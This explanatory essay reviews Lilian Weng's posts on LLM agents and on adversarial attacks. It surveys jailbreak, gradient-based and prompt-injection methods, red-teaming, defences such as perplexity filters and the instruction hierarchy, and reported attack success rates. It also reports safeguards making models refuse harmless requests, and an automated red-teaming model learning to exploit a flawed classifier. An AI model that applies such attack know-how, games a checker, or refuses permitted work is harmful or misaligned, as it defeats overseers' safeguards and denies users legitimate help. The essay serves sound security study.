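An earlier tutorial for LangGraph, LangChain's tool for building agents, indexed Weng's 2023 posts on agents, prompt engineering and adversarial attacks. Its sample question is about the types of agent memory Weng describes. The model's answer includes short-term and long-term memory but omits sensory memory, because the search returned pieces of the overview and not the passage that lists all three. The omission is a small example of Weng's point in the agents post that retrieval is less powerful than attention over a whole text.

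By October 2026, LangChain had replaced the three posts in this tutorial with three from 2024, on reward hacking, hallucination and video generation. LangChain therefore seems to have used the blog partly as a source of long, well-organised public pages, whatever their subject. LangChain's *Markdownify* page, which is about converting web pages to a simpler text format, loads the June post but doesn't use its ideas.

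Other people copied the examples along with the code. *LangGraph*, a set of Korean tutorial notes, indexes the same three 2023 posts, and a Chinese translation of the RAG tutorial keeps the June post as its sample text.

*Some Notes of LLM Agents*, on a personal blog, follows the headings of Weng's post from planning to the three limits and cites it as the source. The online course notes *LLM applications* list it as a reference. Within four days of publication, a member of a programming forum had recommended it and shared a summary by GPT-4. Academic databases record citations of blog posts unevenly, so citation counts would add little.

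### Where the scheme came from

All the parts of Weng's scheme predate her post. MRKL and ReAct date from 2022. AutoGPT's instructions covered long-term memory, self-criticism and a list of 20 commands, and Park and colleagues had combined memory, planning and reflection in April 2023. Su points out that the idea of an agent goes back to the beginnings of AI research. Weng's contribution was to sort this work under three headings and summarize it in one diagram.

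Others may have taken those headings from her. COSCUP's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2023), the programme entry for a talk at a Taiwanese open-source conference, has the subtitle "Planning, Memory, Tool Use". The talk took place on 30 July, five weeks after the post, and discussed AutoGPT, BabyAGI and Park's characters, all of which Weng mentions. But the entry does not name her, and a speaker who studied the same projects could have chosen the same three terms independently.

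## The post on adversarial attacks and defences

An agent that can read web pages and send emails gives an attacker more to exploit than a chatbot does. Weng's October post surveys adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model give a wrong answer or one its developers trained it to avoid. She covers attacks on a trained model in use, where the attacker chooses the input but cannot change the weights. She leaves out attempts to extract training data or private information from a model, as well as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

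### Access to the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change to the input would affect the output. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are free to download. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send text through an interface and read the reply, as a ChatGPT user does.

Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. Weng reports that some attacks developed on open models also worked on commercial ones. She adds that one of the open models was trained on outputs from GPT-3.5, so this test was closer to a white-box attack than it looked.

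Text is harder to attack than images because it is discrete. An attacker can slightly change each number in an image in whichever direction most increases the model's error, but there are no such small steps between words. According to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023), one calculation of these changes can be enough to attack an image, while the text attacks of the time took thousands of runs of the model. Text attackers have more freedom in one respect, because a prompt can look strange if nobody reads it, whereas changes to an image usually have to be invisible to people.

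### Five families of attack

Weng sorts the methods into five families:

- Token manipulation: the attacker changes a few words without changing the meaning, so that the model makes a mistake.
- Gradient-based attacks: a program uses the model's weights to search for text that makes an unwanted output more likely.
- Jailbreak prompting: people look by trial and error for wording that gets around safety training.
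- Human red-teaming: people deliberately test a model to find its failures, sometimes with the help of software.
- Model red-teaming: another model writes the test inputs.

Only the gradient-based attacks require the weights. Developers use the last two families mostly for defence, to find failures before others do.

Weng takes two explanations of why jailbreaks work from Wei and colleagues. A model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its safety training, and safety training covers fewer kinds of text than the model can understand. She gives only three sentences to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. Prompt injection has since become one of the main security problems for agents.

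### Judging whether an attack worked

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it changes the label from right to wrong. Judging an attack on a model that writes text means deciding whether the output is harmful, and Weng writes that this takes a very good classifier or human review.

Small error rates can badly distort the results. Suppose a test produces 10,000 answers, 50 of them harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 45 harmful answers and 199 harmless ones.

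Automated red-teaming can make this worse. Perez and colleagues train the attacking model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the classifier flags the target's answer. If the classifier has a flaw, the attacking model can learn to exploit it repeatedly, and Weng warns that the result may be "just an attack on the classifier". The method also tends to settle on one successful pattern, so a high success rate may reflect a single weakness. Weng also mentions the objection that developers could use a good classifier directly to filter training data or block harmful answers.

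More recent tests try to reduce these errors by checking results twice. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, in which every apparent success was independently judged a second time. The second judgement removes many false alarms but cannot recover harmful answers that the first check missed. People can also disagree about what counts as a success. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

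### Evidence from human red-teaming

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler and colleagues asked contractors to find violent text that a classifier would miss. Weng reports that software suggesting which words to change cut the average time per example from 20 minutes to 13. She leaves out that, after the researchers trained the classifier on earlier attacks, the contractors needed 44 minutes without the software and 26 with it. The training more than doubled the time contractors needed without the software, but with it they needed only six minutes more than they had needed without it before the training.

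Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks that people made in conversation with Anthropic's models, which had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion weights. Among models trained with RLHF, larger ones were harder to attack. The other three types, including a plain language model and one instructed to be harmless, showed no such trend. These results may not hold for automated attacks.

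### The robust training objective

Weng opens her section on defence with a formula by Madry and colleagues, who developed it for image classifiers:

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y; θ)]

- x is an input, such as a photo, and y is its correct label.
- θ stands for the model's weights.
- δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make.
- L is the loss, calculated here for the correct label.
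- E is the average over all the data.

The inner part, "max over δ", finds the most damaging change to each input. The outer part, "min over θ", finds the weights that keep the average loss low after those changes. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.1 on ordinary photos and 3.0 on the worst altered versions, and another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training would select the first set. Robust training would select the second because its loss on the altered photos is lower, so the resulting model is somewhat less accurate on ordinary photos.

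Weng calls the formula neat but notes that it was made for continuous inputs and classification. Nobody can add a small number to a word. The set S is also hard to define for text, because adding "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence, while a complete rewrite can keep the meaning. A request can have many acceptable answers instead of one correct y. Computing time is another obstacle. Jain and colleagues write that training an image model this way takes fewer than ten attack calculations per training step, but a single strong attack on an LLM could take hours.

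### The defences and their costs

The simplest defence in the post is to instruct the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. Weng reports that this can greatly reduce jailbreaks, but it also makes the model more cautious in harmless work such as creative writing. It can also confuse a model asked to classify text as safe or unsafe.

For most of the other defences she relies on Jain and colleagues, who tested them against one automated attack. These are their results for Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion weights:

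| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 79% | 0% | Flags 11% of harmless prompts |
| Paraphrasing | 79% | 5% | Answer quality about 10% lower |
| Retokenization | 79% | 52% | Answer quality about 12% lower, and prompts take up more tokens |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Automated attacks often produce gibberish with a far higher perplexity, so a filter that flags high-perplexity prompts can catch them. But the filter also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts on average across five models, which is too many to reject outright. An attacker can search for more fluent text, though this made the attack less effective. Jailbreaks written by people usually read like ordinary language, so the filter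 does little to stop them.

Paraphrasing has another model reword the prompt, which usually destroys the attacker's exact string. Retokenization splits tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing", for the same purpose. Weng says retokenization cut attack success from over 90% to 40%. The paper's detailed results are weaker, with attack success falling from 95% to 52% on the model Guanaco and rising from 70% to 78% on the model Falcon.

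Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data, with refusals as the correct answers. Weng says that people consider it the strongest defence, but Jain and colleagues found that it changed attack success by less than one percentage point. This was a weak test of the method, because they trained on attacks written by people and tested on automated ones. Weng mistakenly attributes this result to a second version, which also trained the model away from harmful answers. That version left the model repeating the same words, and the researchers did not score it.

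A defence's good result against one attack may not last. Schwinn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, re-examined a recent defence and found that a new defence's robustness is easy to overestimate.

### Repeated attempts

Even a defence that stops 99% of attempts is weak against someone who can keep trying. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is:

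1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports prompt-injection results from February 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% by the 20th, but it was 78.6% by the 200th, probably because some targets were much harder than others. With safeguards, the chance by the 200th attempt was 57.1%, still far too high for an agent with access to private data.

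The same calculation applies to newer safeguards. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks one well-known jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That is a strong result for a single attempt, but Anthropic also needs to notice and stop people who keep trying.

A second defence helps a lot if it fails on different inputs. If two independent defences each miss 1% of attempts, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls from 63% to 1%. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and later checks for misuse. Its GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves 8.5% for the other layers to catch.

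One layer of defence can also hide another's failures. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early version of a later OpenAI model with its outer classifiers switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model rarely refused the requests in one test, although versions with all their safeguards always refused them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request without the classifiers.

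### The instruction hierarchy

In April 2024, while running Safety Systems, Weng co-wrote *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a defence that her post had not covered. She and her co-authors argue that LLMs are vulnerable partly because they give text from every source the same authority. They propose a fixed order of priority, with the developer's instructions (the system message) first, then the user's messages, then text from tools, such as web pages.

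The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher ones. If a developer sets up a car sales assistant, a user may ask it to reply in Spanish but may not order it to sell a car for $1. The researchers created training examples of both kinds. For a conflicting instruction, the correct output was usually the answer the model would have given without seeing that instruction. Instructions on web pages always counted as conflicting, a simplification the researchers hoped to refine.

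They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a similar model trained without them. Robustness improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks. However, the model refused more harmless requests in two tests designed to provoke this mistake. They also write that the models are "likely still vulnerable" to powerful attacks.

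Wallace and colleagues cite an earlier 2024 paper that trained models to ignore instructions in user input. Their advance was to rank several sources of instructions and let the model follow harmless ones from the lower ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends their method to five levels, but overstates its novelty by calling it the first training-based response to prompt injection. OpenAI still tests whether its models follow the instruction hierarchy, which its *Safety evaluations hub* lists as a separate category alongside jailbreaks.

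### How system cards measure robustness

A system card is a company's published document on a model's abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divides robustness into fixed sets of jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several conversation turns, and prompt injection. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gives attack success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. The setting can matter a lot, since the kind of attack that often worked through a computer screen failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

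Results have improved since then. The Decoder reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even with no successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar ones could be about 2%, and new kinds of attack could succeed more often.

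Companies also choose which results to emphasise. Anthropic highlighted Mythos 5's score on Gray Swan's test, the best yet. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had played this down in the system card. Both claims can be true, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.

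The drawbacks Weng described remain. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and are triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

### The short section on defence

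Only about an eighth of the October post is about defence. Weng headed that part "Peek into Mitigation", wrote that she was "not trying to be comprehensive", and said the subject needed a post of its own. The imbalance partly reflects the state of research at the time. The paper she relied on most was less than two months old and described its methods as baselines.

The post explains how models fail much better than it explains how companies protect them. Weng could have said more about classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs, since her applied research team had built one to detect unwanted content. She mentions the idea only in passing, as an objection to automated red-teaming. She also says little about limiting what an agent is allowed to do, which can reduce the damage when an attack succeeds.

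Apart from tutorials that load several of Weng's posts as sample text, there is less evidence of people using this post than the one on agents. Even the instruction hierarchy paper cites her June post instead, for its comparison of an LLM to an operating system. A Chinese translation, last updated in December 2024, links to the original and covers the whole post, including the formulas. It repeats the 40% figure for retokenization and the mix-up over adversarial training, but changes Weng's remark that defence needs a separate post into advice to read more of the literature.
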